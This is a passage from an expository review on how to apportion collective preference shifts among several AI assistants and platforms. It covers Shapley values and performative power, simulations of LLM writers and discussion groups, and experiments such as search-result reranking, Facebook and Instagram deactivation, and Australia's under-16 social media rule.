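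Penalties are less clear-cut. Suppose again that promoting the option earns each developer 1, and that a regulator charges 1 for every point of a developer's Shapley value. Each developer pays 3.33 in version 2, and A and B pay 5 each in version 3, so they all have a reason to stop. The Shapley charge works in both versions, whereas charging for but-for effects failed in version 2 and charging for add-first effects failed in version 3. But if more than ten assistants were each enough to produce the shift, each developer would pay less than 1 and would still profit from promoting the option.

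The regulator could charge every developer whose assistant was a cause under the NESS test for the full 10 points. This would deter developers however many there were, because an assistant that stopped promoting the option would no longer be a cause. With eleven such assistants, the regulator would collect 110 points for a 10-point shift. That would be far too much as compensation, but a fine meant to deter doesn't have to match the size of the shift.

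## Models and simulations of several systems acting on one population

Every division so far started from a completed v(S) table. Completing one for real systems requires an account of how they compete for users and how users respond. Models of competing platforms describe this with equations, while computer simulations use artificial populations.

### Performative power

If a platform predicts that someone will like a video and therefore shows it at the top of the page, the person becomes more likely to watch it. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) calls such predictions performative because they influence what they predict. A firm can make its predictions accurate by learning what people already want, or by steering people towards behaviour that is easier to predict.

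Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, measure how far a firm could steer a population U. Let z(u) be some data about person u now, such as hours a week spent watching one genre. Let z_f(u) be what the same data would be if the firm took action f, such as switching to another ranking algorithm. The firm's performative power is

P = sup_f (1/|U|) · Σ_u E[ dist( z(u), z_f(u) ) ]

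Here dist is the distance between the two values, and E is the average over random outcomes. For each action the firm could take, the formula gives the average change per person. The supremum, sup, is the largest of these averages, or the limit they approach if there is no largest.

Suppose a single feed serves a whole country. If it never recommended crime dramas, 20 per cent of viewers would like them. The share rises by 5 points for every 10 per cent of viewers to whom the feed recommends them. It now recommends them to 40 per cent of viewers, so it has added 20 points, and 40 per cent of viewers like them. If it stopped, the share would fall by 20 points, and if it recommended them to everyone, the share would rise by 30, to 70 per cent. Its performative power is the larger of these two changes, 30 points, although it has contributed 20. A feed that had never recommended crime dramas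 would have contributed nothing and would have a performative power of 50 points.

Performative power also differs from a collective preference shift because it counts each person's movement, so opposite movements don't cancel out. If everyone who changes moves in the same direction, and each developer's only alternative is to stop promoting the option, performative power equals the but-for effect. It is therefore 0 for all three assistants in version 2, where any one of them is enough.

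The measure is easier to apply than older measures of market power because nobody has to decide which firms belong to the market. If a regulator overlooks a rival, the rival's influence still shows in how people respond. Researchers also don't need to test every action, because the effect of any one action is a lower bound on the firm's power. Hardt and colleagues cite an earlier study of search advertising, in which moving an advert from the second slot to the first added 0.0048 clicks per showing, about 21 per cent of the second slot's average of 0.0233. Applying this figure to the whole population assumes no interference between users. A later experiment, covered in the next section, measured performative power for search engines.

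### When each user has one firm

Hardt and colleagues then examine this power when several firms share a population. In their simplest market, each user picks one of C equal firms at random. A change to one firm's algorithm therefore has a 1 in C chance of reaching any given user, so the firm has 1/C of a monopolist's power. If all C firms act together, their powers add up to the monopolist's.

If the crime-drama example has ten feeds instead of one, each feed has a power of 3 points and has contributed 2. The contributions add up to the full 20 points, as in version 1. They add up because nobody uses two feeds, nobody switches when a feed changes, and viewers don't influence each other.

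The last condition fails in the earlier example of two AI editors, based on the model of Tsirtsis and colleagues. If each firm can only run its editor or switch it off, it has about 42 per cent of the power of a monopolist running both editors, instead of 50 per cent.

As the number of firms grows, each firm's power approaches zero, and so does its gain from steering. Hardt and colleagues show that, if all the firms behave alike, the market approaches a stable point, where each firm's algorithm is the best fit to the population that all the algorithms together have produced. In the crime-drama example, 40 per cent is such a point, because the feeds recommend crime dramas to 40 per cent of viewers and 40 per cent like them. With 1,000 feeds, none could move the national share by more than 0.03 points, yet the share is 20 points higher than it would be without the feeds. Each of the 1,000 developers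 could truthfully say that it had almost no power and was only giving people what they wanted.

Hardt and colleagues cite studies by Narang and colleagues and by Piliouras and Yu on whether several firms that retrain their algorithms at the same time settle into an equilibrium. The subtitle of Piliouras and Yu's study mentions chaos as well as stability, and chaos would make it harder to define a baseline for any one firm.

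### When two firms are perfect substitutes

The other market result concerns two firms that offer the same service, so people always choose the one with the better terms. These people could be, for example, video creators who want a platform to accept them. Each creator has a score, and each firm accepts everyone at or above a threshold. Raising a score takes effort, so creators do it only if acceptance is worth it. Firms make money on some of the creators they accept and lose money on others.

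Hardt and colleagues prove that each firm's performative power is zero when both use the same threshold and neither can gain by changing it. In the proof, a firm may choose only thresholds at which it does not lose money, given its rival's threshold.

A simplified example shows why the power is zero. Suppose creators' original scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100, and creators are willing to raise their scores by up to 10 points to be accepted. Raising a score doesn't make a creator more profitable. A firm earns 1 from each profitable creator it accepts and loses 1 on each of the others. Creators with original scores below 40 are never profitable. Above 40, the chance that a creator is profitable rises steadily with the original score, reaching certainty at 100.

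Both firms then settle on a threshold of 50. Creators who started at 40 or above reach it, half of them are profitable, and the firms break even. If one firm raises its threshold, its creators all move to the rival and keep their scores. If one firm lowers its threshold, it attracts every creator, including unprofitable ones who started below 40, and loses money. The restriction rules out lowering the threshold in this way, so neither firm can change anyone's score.

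But the creators who originally scored between 40 and 50 have still climbed to 50, a rise of 5 points on average. They make up a tenth of all creators, so the population's average score is 0.5 points above its original level. Performative power doesn't include this rise because it measures change from creators' current scores.

This is overdetermination, as in version 2. With neither firm there would be no rise, and with either firm alone at the same threshold the rise would be 0.5, the same as with both. Each firm has a but-for effect of 0, an add-first effect of 0.5 and a Shapley value of 0.25.

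If one firm is willing to lose money, its power is no longer zero. By lowering its threshold to 45, it would attract all the creators. Some would drop back from 50, and others who had not bothered to climb would now do so. The average change would be 0.75 points, so the firm's power would be at least that much.

The effect of removing one firm also depends on whether the other would adapt. If one firm closed and the other kept its threshold at 50, nobody's score would change. But a monopolist would do better with a threshold of 80, which only creators who started at 70 or above would find worth reaching. Those who had climbed to 50 would fall back to their starting scores, and those who started between 70 and 80 would climb to 80. Creators' scores would move by an average of 1 point, but the rises and falls would cancel out, leaving the population's average unchanged.

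Hardt and colleagues suggest that regulators could use performative power to flag markets that deserve investigation. A regulator that tested these two firms one at a time would find nothing to flag. It would have to consider what would happen if both firms changed together. A firm can therefore have zero performative power either because it contributes nothing or because its rival duplicates its contribution.

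The creators in this model change their behaviour to earn a reward, and would change it back if both firms closed. People whose preferences have changed might not change back, and then even measuring what happens when both firms are removed would underestimate the firms' effect.

### Simulated writers

Models of preference change often include only one system. For example, *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* (Lankireddy, Nair and Manjunath, 2025) studies one recommender whose users come to prefer what it shows them. The paper presents its inclusion of several users as filling a gap in earlier work.

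Thejaswi, Kulshreshta and Oettershagen (2026), in *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use*, model a population of writers who repeatedly use an LLM. Each simulated writer is a list of probabilities, one for each linguistic feature, such as a word choice or a sentence structure. Writer i has a preferred style r_i, which never changes, and a level of conformity λ between 0 and 1. If everyone uses the same model, and its style q stays fixed, each writer's style settles at

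p_i = (1 − λ) r_i + λ q

With λ = 0.5, the difference between any two writers shrinks by half. If the developer instead keeps retraining the shared model on what the writers produce, and all writers are equally conformist and count equally in training, q moves to the average of their preferred styles. The model's original slant disappears, but the differences between writers still shrink by half. A study that measured only the population's average style would therefore find no long-run effect and miss the large loss of diversity.

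Personalisation preserves more of the differences between writers. Each writer has a separate model, which learns from that writer's text with weight ρ and from everyone's text with weight 1 − ρ. The difference between two writers is then (1 − λ)/(1 − ρλ) times the difference between their preferred styles. With λ = 0.5, three quarters of the difference remains when ρ = 2/3, and all of it remains when ρ = 1.

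Thejaswi and colleagues also simulated 100 writers and 10 features over 200 steps, and repeated this 100 times. They measured diversity with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two styles are identical. Average final diversity rose from about 0.057 with no personalisation to 0.171 with full personalisation. They did not estimate the parameters from real writing, so these figures illustrate the mechanism but don't predict how large the effect would be.

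Even within the simulation, we cannot separate one assistant's contribution from another's, because each writer uses only one kind of assistance. But the equation is easy to extend to writers who use two models. Suppose writers would prefer to use a certain phrase in 10 per cent of their paragraphs, models A and B both use it in 30 per cent, and writers give each model a weight of 0.2. Together the models raise the writers' use of the phrase by 8 points, to 18 per cent. If B disappears and writers return its weight to their own style, the rise falls to 4 points, so B's but-for effect is 4 points. If they transfer the weight to A instead, the rise stays at 8 points and B's but-for effect is 0. The observed shift is the same in both cases, so calculating B's effect requires an assumption about how writers would reassign its weight.

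Writers can also make one another's position worse. Thejaswi and colleagues let each writer choose λ by weighing the reward for sounding like the model, b, against the cost of abandoning their own style, c, and the value of standing out from other writers, θ. The best choice for the writer is

λ = (b − θ) / (b − θ + c)

provided b is at least θ. The best choice for the group replaces θ with 2θ, because each writer's distinctiveness also helps the others stand out. If b = 3, c = 1 and θ = 1, writers choose 2/3, although 1/2 would be better for everyone. Measured by squared distance, diversity falls to 11 per cent of its original level instead of 25 per cent. An analyst who counts users as players could attribute that extra loss to the writers, though they would not have suffered it without the model.

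Strictly speaking, nobody's preferences change in this model, since r_i is fixed. The population's language becomes more uniform because writers depart from the styles they prefer.

### Simulated discussions

Grisold and Schneider (2026), in *GenAI as an 'Invisible Hand' in Opinion Dynamics*, simulated group discussions of 50 controversial statements, for example that parents should have the right to genetically modify their unborn children. LLMs played the participants. Each participant had a profile, rated a statement on a five-point scale and explained the rating. Over seven rounds, they read other participants' views, and in some groups an assistant's, then rated the statement again. They remembered only their last four interactions.

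The baseline was the same groups without an assistant. Grisold and Schneider measured how far apart the final average ratings were, ignoring direction:

| Assistant's instructions and information | Mixed groups | Groups of similar people |
|---|---|---|
| Be neutral, no information about the user | 0.069 | 0.123 |
| Disagree, no information about the user | 0.123 | 0.128 |
| Disagree, with the user's profile | 0.211 | (larger than without a profile) |

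The neutral assistant had nearly twice as much effect in groups of similar people, probably because it interrupted their tendency to reinforce each other's views. An assistant's influence therefore depends partly on who is using it, and the same assistant could be responsible for a different share of the shift in two countries.

In the writing model, personalisation preserves diversity because the assistant learns from the writer. But in the group discussions, it made a disagreeing assistant more influential, because the assistant used the person's profile to choose its arguments. A developer that advertises "personalisation" could be building an assistant that learns from its users or one that uses their profiles to persuade them.

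The table's figures are small for a five-point scale, and they would be above zero even if the assistant did nothing, since two random runs rarely end with identical averages. They also ignore direction, so two assistants pushing in opposite directions would both get positive scores, even though their effects might cancel out. Grisold and Schneider treat the results as hypotheses to test on people.

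Each discussion had at most one assistant, so the design estimates only add-first effects, not but-for effects. The simulation used three LLMs, from the Mistral, Qwen and Gemma families, but the main results average over them. Results were fairly similar across the models for which kinds of assistant were most influential (correlations between 0.65 and 0.96), but less similar for which statements people changed their minds on (between 0.30 and 0.38). Version 2 requires assistants that would shift the same preference by the same amount. The low correlations for statements offer little support for that, although random noise would also lower them.

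*Measuring Model-Specific Alignment Drift in LLM-Based Opinion Dynamics* (Djurdjevac Conrad, Pokutta and Schütte, 2026) compared six named models, using LLMs as the population itself, with no assistant. Ten copies of one model, each with its own persona, discussed subsidies for electric vehicles over 20 rounds. After each round they answered a six-item survey, which placed their opinions between −1 and +1. The standard deviation of their opinions was 0.47 at the start.

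Opinions converged in all six populations, but some would have converged without any discussion. In a control condition, the agents answered the same survey repeatedly without hearing from each other. The table shows the change in the spread of opinions relative to the starting point and to this control.

| Model playing the population | Change from the start | Difference from the control |
|---|---|---|
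| GPT-4.1 | −0.13 | −0.26 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | −0.11 | +0.09 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | −0.26 | −0.14 |
| Claude Opus 5 | −0.31 | +0.02 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | −0.35 | −0.16 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −0.39 | −0.08 |

The measured effect of discussion clearly depends on the choice of baseline, even when researchers control everything else. Discussion seems to have had a large effect on Claude Opus 5 agents and a small one on GPT-4.1 agents when the baseline is where they started. The pattern reverses when the baseline is a control without discussion, because Claude Opus 5 agents converged almost as much in the control, while GPT-4.1 agents moved further apart. The exact figures are uncertain because each condition had only three to five runs, and the control also removed the task of writing statements.

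With strongly committed personas, by contrast, every Claude Opus 5 agent stayed on its original side without discussion, but only 60 per cent did with discussion.

Each population consisted of a single model, so the experiment cannot divide a shift among models. It does show that the choice of model to play the people can change the result as much as the influence under study, which is a problem for anyone who wants to use simulated people to apportion responsibility. Cau, Failla and Rossetti (2026), in *Collective Opinion Dynamics in Structured LLM Populations*, found a similar dependence when they varied how much agents associated with others who shared their opinion. Using two models, they concluded that neither the network nor the model alone explained the results, because the two interacted. A model's effect in one network may therefore be a poor guide to its effect in another.

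### Calculating shares from a simulation

None of these simulations lets the same people use several assistants and then removes one, so none calculates shares. Doing so would be feasible, since three assistants require eight settings, one for each row of the v(S) table, and Grisold and Schneider already ran ten for other purposes. Researchers would have to keep the profiles and statements the same across settings, record the direction of each change, and repeat the runs often enough to distinguish the effects from noise. They could then calculate but-for effects, add-first effects and Shapley values from the same runs. Repeating the runs with different models playing the people would show how much the shares depended on the choice of model.

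The programmers would still have to decide what simulated people do when their usual assistant disappears. In the writing example, that choice changed B's but-for effect from 4 points to 0. Researchers have to observe real users to find out how often they switch to another assistant.

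## Experiments and bans that change or remove a platform

Researchers can remove any assistant from a simulation, but they can't remove one from a whole country. In experiments with real people, they usually change one system for some volunteers, or pay them to give it up, while everyone else carries on as before. Occasionally a government tries to ban several platforms for a whole age group. Each approach fills in a different part of the v(S) table, depending on who loses the system and what they can still use.

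### Rearranging search results

Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024), in *An engine not a camera*, tested how far a search engine can steer its users' clicks, which gives a lower bound on the search engine's performative power. The researchers did not control a search engine, so they wrote a browser extension that rearranged the results page before the user saw it. Between September 2023 and January 2024, the extension collected 45,625 usable clicks from 85 people, nearly 99 per cent of them on Google and the rest on Bing.

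For each new Google search, the extension chose one of seven arrangements at random. It could leave the page unchanged, swap two of the top three results (in three ways), hide the shopping boxes, hide the boxes and the ads, or hide both and swap the top two results. When it moved the top result down one place, that result's share of clicks fell from 43 to 24 per cent. Moving it down two places lowered its share by 27 percentage points. Whichever result came first got the most clicks, so a search engine that learned people's preferences from their clicks would tend to confirm its own ranking. Google's usual top result got more clicks in first place than the other results did there, which suggests that relevance also mattered.

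The design measures changes in behaviour but cannot detect lasting changes in preferences. Because the extension chose a new arrangement for each search, the analysis has to assume that one search doesn't affect what the same person does in the next. If the rearranged pages had slowly changed what people wanted, the change would have carried over into every arrangement, and comparing the arrangements would have missed it. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues kept their alterations small partly to make this assumption reasonable. An earlier experiment on Bing, part of a European Commission investigation, ended after a week because users reacted to the drop in quality.

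The most useful finding for apportionment is that two changes made together had much less effect than the sum of their separate effects. On searches where Google normally showed a shopping box, adding ads and boxes reduced clicks on the top result by 44 per cent. Moving that result down one place reduced them by slightly more, and doing both reduced them by 66 per cent.

These four conditions give a complete v(S) table for two influences. If each change alone reduces clicks by about 44 per cent, the add-first effects sum to 88 percentage points. Undoing either change would restore about 22 points, so the but-for effects sum to 44. The Shapley value gives each change 33. This matches the rule for overlapping contributions, although some overlap was inevitable because a result can't lose more than all its clicks. The estimates are rough because such searches made up only 3.2 per cent of the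 data. Both changes were to one company's page, so the estimates divide the loss of clicks between two design choices rather than two firms.

### Switching X's feed algorithm on and off

Gauthier and colleagues' experiment on X lasted about seven weeks, long enough to detect changes in opinion. Before it began, 76 per cent of participants used the default algorithmic feed and 24 per cent used the chronological one. Gauthier and colleagues randomly assigned everyone to one of the two feeds, so they could test the effects of both switching the algorithm on and switching it off.

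Among the 1,206 people who started on the chronological feed, switching the algorithm on increased the priority they gave to issues that Republicans consider important, such as immigration and crime, by 4.7 percentage points. It also made them 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, and 7.4 points less likely to have a positive view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky. These estimates are uncertain, and the 95 per cent confidence interval for the first runs from 0.7 to 8.7 points. Among the 3,759 people who started on the algorithmic feed, switching it off changed the same three measures by a point or less, and none of the changes was statistically significant.

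Switching off an algorithm doesn't necessarily reverse its influence. A regulator that tested X this way would have found a but-for effect close to zero and might have wrongly concluded that the algorithm had no political influence. People on X kept following the activist accounts they had found through the algorithm, which would partly explain why switching it off had so little effect. Gauthier and colleagues point out that an earlier study of Facebook and Instagram also found no political effects when it replaced algorithmic feeds with chronological ones. That study could have missed an earlier effect that persisted after the algorithm was removed.

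Another possible explanation is selection. Users who started on the chronological feed had opted out of the default, and they may have been easier to influence than other users. This matters when estimating the algorithm's total contribution. If it had moved the 76 per cent of participants on the algorithmic feed by 4.7 points each, the average across all participants would have moved by about 3.6 points. That figure assumes that users who kept the default responded like the minority who had opted out. It also assumes that users whose opinions changed did not influence anyone else, and that activists would have posted the same things with fewer followers.

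The experiment couldn't test the last two assumptions, because X's algorithm kept running for most users. Any effect the algorithm had on the wider conversation reached both experimental groups, so comparing the groups couldn't reveal it.

An experiment's results may also depend on when it is run. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026), a modelling study, estimates that a chronological feed reduces engagement on average but increases it in about a third of months. If the feed's effect on opinions varies in the same way, which the study doesn't show, results from seven weeks in one summer may not be typical.

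The measured effect also depends on what replaces the current feed. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024) kept X's algorithm and used a browser extension to move posts expressing partisan hostility or anti-democratic attitudes. One experiment moved them down participants' feeds, and another moved some up. This changed affective polarisation, which is roughly how much more warmly people feel towards their own party than towards the other. Gauthier and colleagues found no such effect when they replaced the whole algorithmic feed with a chronological one. These results are compatible because the studies compared X's feed with different alternatives. A claim about how much X's algorithm contributes to partisan hostility is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the alternative.

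### What a trial of one assistant measures

The experiments on slanted autocomplete in *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* also changed one system and nothing else in people's lives. A trial that randomly assigned people to talk to a persuasive chatbot would do the same. Because participants have already heard from other assistants, feeds and friends, such a trial measures the effect of adding one more system to all the others they already have.

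This resembles a but-for effect for one person at a time. In version 2 of the running example, where any one assistant is enough, researchers would find no effect if they recruited people who already used B and C and gave half of them A. If they recruited people who had never used an assistant and knew nobody who had, they would find the full 10 points, because the trial would measure something close to A's add-first effect. The same trial could therefore find a smaller effect every year as similar assistants spread, even if A became no less persuasive.

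A short trial can instead overstate an assistant's influence, because participants see only that assistant and other sources can't contradict it until the session ends. Few trials record enough about people's other AI use to correct for either problem.

### Paying people to leave Facebook or Instagram

Changing a system leaves its users in place, so to see where people go without it, researchers have to persuade them to leave. Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2024), in *The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election*, did this in two parallel experiments before the US presidential election. All participants had been spending more than 15 minutes a day on Facebook or Instagram. The researchers offered a random 27 per cent of them $150 to deactivate their accounts for six weeks and the others $25 to do so for only the first week, so the comparison covers the remaining five weeks.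 The payments reduced daily use by about 83 per cent, and the researchers adjusted their estimates for people who broke the agreement.

The table gives some of the results in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how much people typically differ from one another. For comparison, college graduates in the study scored a little over half an SD higher than other people on knowledge of the news.

| | Leaving Facebook | Leaving Instagram |
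|---|---|---|
| Participants | 19,857 | 15,585 |
| Effect on political participation, mostly online | −0.167 SD | −0.090 SD |
| Effect on affective polarisation | −0.031 SD, not significant | −0.030 SD, not significant |
| Daily minutes on the app among people who stayed | about 43 | about 16 |
| Share of that time that moved to other social media and news apps | about 26% | about 57% |

Leaving either platform had no significant effect on opinions about eight political issues, and the confidence intervals ruled out changes in polarisation on those issues of more than 0.04 SD. Leaving Facebook may have reduced votes for Trump by the equivalent of 1.3 per cent of his voters switching to Joe Biden, but this estimate narrowly missed the significance threshold the researchers had set in advance.

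Small effects may look large beside a slow trend. Allcott and colleagues cite an estimate that affective polarisation in the US has risen by 0.021 SD a year since 1978. The estimated effect of leaving Facebook, 0.031 SD, would undo about a year and a half of that rise. But the confidence interval runs from almost zero to about three years' worth, and the trend began long before Facebook existed, so dividing the effect by the trend would not give Facebook's share of it.

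An earlier experiment found a larger effect on opinions about issues. Before the 2018 midterm elections, Allcott, Braghieri, Eichmeyer and Gentzkow randomised 2,897 Facebook users and found that a shorter deactivation reduced issue polarisation by 0.10 SD. Allcott and colleagues suggest that people may have been getting so much political information from other sources in 2020 that removing Facebook made less difference. If so, the measured effect was smaller because other sources duplicated Facebook's influence, as we would expect if opinions were overdetermined. They also suggest that the results may differ because the two surveys asked about different issues, and the data don't show which explanation is right.

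### How much influence people replace

In version 2, A's but-for effect is zero only if something else takes over all of A's influence. For Facebook and Instagram, researchers measured how much time people spent on alternatives by tracking the phones of participants who agreed to it. People who left Facebook spent about 2 more minutes a day on Instagram, 8 more on other social apps such as YouTube and Snapchat, and 1 more on news apps. People who left Instagram also spent about 8 more minutes a day on other social apps, but hardly any more on Facebook.

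If every minute on these apps had the same influence, people who left Facebook would lose 74 per cent of its influence and people who left Instagram would lose 43 per cent. These users therefore fell between version 1, where nobody replaces a missing assistant, and version 2, where everyone does. But minutes are not equally influential, and a YouTube video may shift someone's preferences in a different direction from a Facebook post. If a platform closed permanently, its users might also replace more of it than these people did, because their friends and favourite creators would move too.

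However, people who left either platform reported getting political information from television news and online news outlets slightly less often. Across all the sources in the survey, the drop was about 4 per cent. One explanation is that Facebook and Instagram had been showing them those outlets' stories. In that case, a newspaper and the platform that distributes it reinforce each other, as A and B do in version 3, and removing the platform also removes some of the newspaper's influence. People may instead have paid less attention to politics or misreported what they had read.

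Meta owns both platforms, so the time that moved from Facebook to Instagram stayed within one company. Because the experiments were separate, they cannot show what would have happened if people had left both. Adding the two sets of effects would not show this either, because the platforms may duplicate each other's influence.

The participants were also unusual. Facebook showed invitations to 10.6 million people, and about 1 in 530 ended up in the main sample. Allcott and colleagues warn that removing a platform for many people could change how everyone gets information and what the media cover, which their experiment could not measure.

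### Leaving alone and leaving together

In *Product market traps in social media*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2026) compare the two situations directly in an experiment. They asked more than 1,000 US college students how much they would need to be paid to deactivate TikTok or Instagram for four weeks. To encourage honest answers, they told the students they might receive real offers based on those answers. The table shows average answers from students who used the platform.

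| Who else leaves | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | would need $55 | would need $47 |
| The researchers also ask the other participants at the university, and some probably leave | would need $39 | would need $37 |
| All participants at the university | would pay $24 | would pay $6 |

On average, users wanted to keep the platform if they had to leave it alone, but wanted it gone if everyone left together. Students who didn't use TikTok wanted it gone even more, and including them raised the average payment for a collective TikTok deactivation to $43. Among people who kept using a platform they wished to see deactivated, the most common reason was fear of missing out. Only 5 per cent of students said they would prefer a world without Maps, a non-social app that the researchers included for comparison.

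*When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2025) points out that standard economic measures of what a product is worth to people take everyone else's use of it as given, and so leave out the harm to people who don't use it. Experiments that pay individuals to leave a platform also hold everyone else's behaviour fixed, so they can't measure any influence that depends on many people using it.

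The experiment concerns how much people value TikTok itself, and did not test whether the platform changed anyone's opinions about politics or housing. But how much people value a platform is also a preference, and TikTok's spread appears to have changed it. This raises an awkward question about the users' own responsibility. If one student left, the pressure on the others would barely change, so that student's but-for effect is close to zero, even though the students together create most of the pressure.

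"Everyone" also meant only the participants at one university. TikTok would have kept operating elsewhere, and students who gave it up could still have used Instagram. The results may not apply to older people or to children.

### Australia's under-16 rule

Since 10 December 2025, Australian law has required certain platforms to take reasonable steps to stop people under 16 from holding accounts. eSafety, the country's online safety regulator, took the view that the rule covered ten platforms, including TikTok, Instagram, YouTube, Snapchat and X. If the rule worked perfectly, researchers could measure the effect of children losing the platforms at the same time as their friends, which they cannot do with paid deactivations. The measured effect would include any influence that the platforms duplicate, but it would be the joint effect of all ten, so researchers could not tell how much was due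 to TikTok and how much to YouTube.

The rule has not worked perfectly. eSafety's *Early days, early insights* (2026) compares a survey of more than 4,000 parents and children just before the rule took effect with a follow-up of about 1,000 of them in March and April 2026. The share of children aged 10 to 15 with an account on a restricted platform fell from 52.4 to 42.1 per cent. The share using social media, with or without an account, fell less, from 86 to 81 per cent, according to The Next Web's *Most Australian teens are still on social media*. About half of the children who still had an account said the platform had not yet asked them to confirm their age.

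There were early signs of substitution. Children reported using messaging apps and online games more often. The share using Pinterest, which was not on eSafety's list, rose from 16.6 to 21.8 per cent. The share using Reddit rose from 6.1 to 9.4 per cent even though eSafety considered it a restricted platform, so some children may have moved from one restricted service to another. The survey did not track minutes from one app to the next as the Facebook and Instagram study did, so these figures don't show how much of the lost use moved to each service.

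A smaller University of Newcastle (Australia) study in *The BMJ* followed 408 adolescents. Outlook India's *85 Pc Of kids Are Still Using Social Media Despite Ban* explains that the study compared those just under 16 with those just over 16 to isolate the law's effect. It found no meaningful difference in use at the age limit, but had too few participants to rule one out. About 85 per cent of those under 16 were still using restricted platforms three months after the law took effect. Xinhua's *Australia's social media ban for under-16s shows limited early impact* (2026) reports that daily use was stable among 12- and 13-year-olds, fell slightly among 14- and 15-year-olds, and rose among those over 16.

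Comparing people on either side of an age limit is a good way to measure the effect of losing one's own account, but not the effect of a group losing a platform. A 15-year-old and a 16-year-old at the same school have many of the same friends. If the rule changed social life for the whole school, it changed both of their lives, so comparing them would miss that effect, however large the study.

eSafety's comparison of children before and after the rule can include effects on the whole group, but it also includes everything else that changed. The first survey took place near the end of the Australian school year and the second during the next one. The children were several months older, and a government campaign had been publicising the rule since October. No Australian children were exempt from the law, so there was no untreated group of the same age to compare them with.

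The same difficulty arises when a platform changes its algorithm for everybody. *Demographic Divides in Political Content Exposure on Facebook* (2026) studied three such changes at Facebook, using a statistical model fitted to the period before each change to forecast a baseline for up to four years afterwards. This kind of forecast covers the whole population, but over four years the algorithm's effect becomes harder to separate from the effects of elections, rival platforms and news events.

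### When a ban changes beliefs without removing the platform

In the Australian surveys, the change closest to a shift in preferences was in what children believed about one another. The share who said it was quite or very true that "most kids my age use social media" fell from 85.1 to 74.0 per cent, about twice the drop in actual use. The share who thought children without social media were missing out fell from 43.3 to 36.3 per cent, and parents reported less pressure to allow what other parents allowed.

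These changes could eventually matter more than the lost accounts. If people want social media partly because their friends have it, believing that fewer friends use it could reduce demand even before many people leave. But publicity about the law may have changed that belief directly. Any later change in what children want would then be partly an effect of the law, so it wouldn't measure how the platforms had influenced them.

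It also rules out the usual correction for people who don't comply. Suppose the share of children who want to be influencers fell by 1 percentage point after the ban, and the share who use social media fell by 5 points. If the law affected children only by getting them to leave, dividing 1 by 5 would give a reduction of 20 points among those who left. If half of the 1-point fall came from publicity that reached everyone, the correct figure would be 10 points. The correction is easier to defend in the Facebook and Instagram experiments, where the researchers paid individuals privately and could expect the payment to work mainly through reduced use.

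Few researchers judge the policy by its early results. According to The National's *Age-verification flaws undermine Australia’s social media ban for under-16s* (2026), an editorial on the *BMJ* study distinguishes the effects of a policy from failures to implement it. eSafety plans further surveys, with larger samples, 12 and 24 months after the start of the rule. Its *Social media age restrictions evaluation* lists outcomes that include mental health, digital habits and family relationships, but not political opinions or values in general. With better enforcement, researchers would therefore learn more from the ban about children's wellbeing than about collective preference shifts.

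### A two-by-two experiment

None of these studies independently varied two companies' systems for the same people. To find out whether the influence of two assistants overlaps, researchers could randomly assign people to one of four groups. Everyone would use both A and B for a month, but each assistant would be either neutral or slanted towards renting a home. Suppose the share of people who preferred renting at the end was:

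| | B neutral | B slanted |
|---|---|---|
| A neutral | 40% | 45% |
| A slanted | 46% | 47% |

A's slant adds 6 points when B is neutral and 2 when B is slanted. B's adds 5 points when A is neutral and 1 when A is slanted. The two slants together add 7 points, less than the 11 that their separate effects would suggest. The overlap is

47 − 46 − 45 + 40 = −4 points

Statisticians call this quantity the interaction. It would be 0 if the two contributions simply added up, and positive if they reinforced each other. A's Shapley value is the average of 6 and 2, which is 4 points, and B's is 3.

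An ordinary trial of A would compare only two of the four groups. It would find an effect of 2 points if B was slanted and everyone used it, and 6 points if B was neutral. Both results would be correct, but neither team could tell from its own data that the other result was possible.

The main drawback is the number of participants required. Researchers need about 4,900 people in total for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a 4-point difference between two groups. For a 4-point interaction, they need about 19,600, because the estimate combines the random errors of four groups, and each group has to be twice as large. This is close to the size of the Facebook deactivation experiment. Asking people about their preferences beforehand and adjusting for the answers would reduce the number.

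Researchers might be able to run such an experiment with a browser extension, without the companies' help. The search-engine study and the reranking study both altered pages as people used them, and one extension could alter a social media feed and an assistant's answers independently of each other. Participants would use their normal accounts, so the results would be more realistic than those from a laboratory. Participants would also keep using everything else, including assistants on their phones that the extension could not reach.

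Assigning individuals would still leave out most interference. To include it, researchers could assign whole towns to the four conditions, so that neighbours heard the same slant. However, people in the same town tend to have similar opinions, so each extra person provides less new information. With 200 participants per town and a correlation of 0.02 between opinions within a town, the experiment would need about five times as many people, or roughly 98,000 in 490 towns. Slanting assistants for entire towns would also be hard to justify ethically, though reducing an existing slant would be easier to defend.

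Replacing assistants with neutral versions, instead of removing them, stops people from looking for other assistants. This makes the overlap between the assistants' effects easier to interpret but leaves out the effect of switching. A regulator considering a ban would need groups that lost A, B or both, along with records of what they used instead.

Researchers could also vary the order. Half of the people assigned to hear both slants could use A for the first month and B for the second, and the other half could start with B. Suppose 47 per cent of each group preferred renting at the end, and each slant had the same effect in the first month as it does alone. A would then add 6 points when it came first and 2 when it came second. If usage logs showed that nearly everyone in the country had asked A first, an analyst could attribute 6 points to A and 1 to B, instead of the Shapley value's 4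 and 3.

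## Observed changes in language and opinion since assistants spread

Until someone runs an experiment like that, most evidence about whole populations comes from what people have written and said since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Researchers have mainly studied word choice, because words are easy to count and archives of text and speech go back years before that date.

### Scientific abstracts

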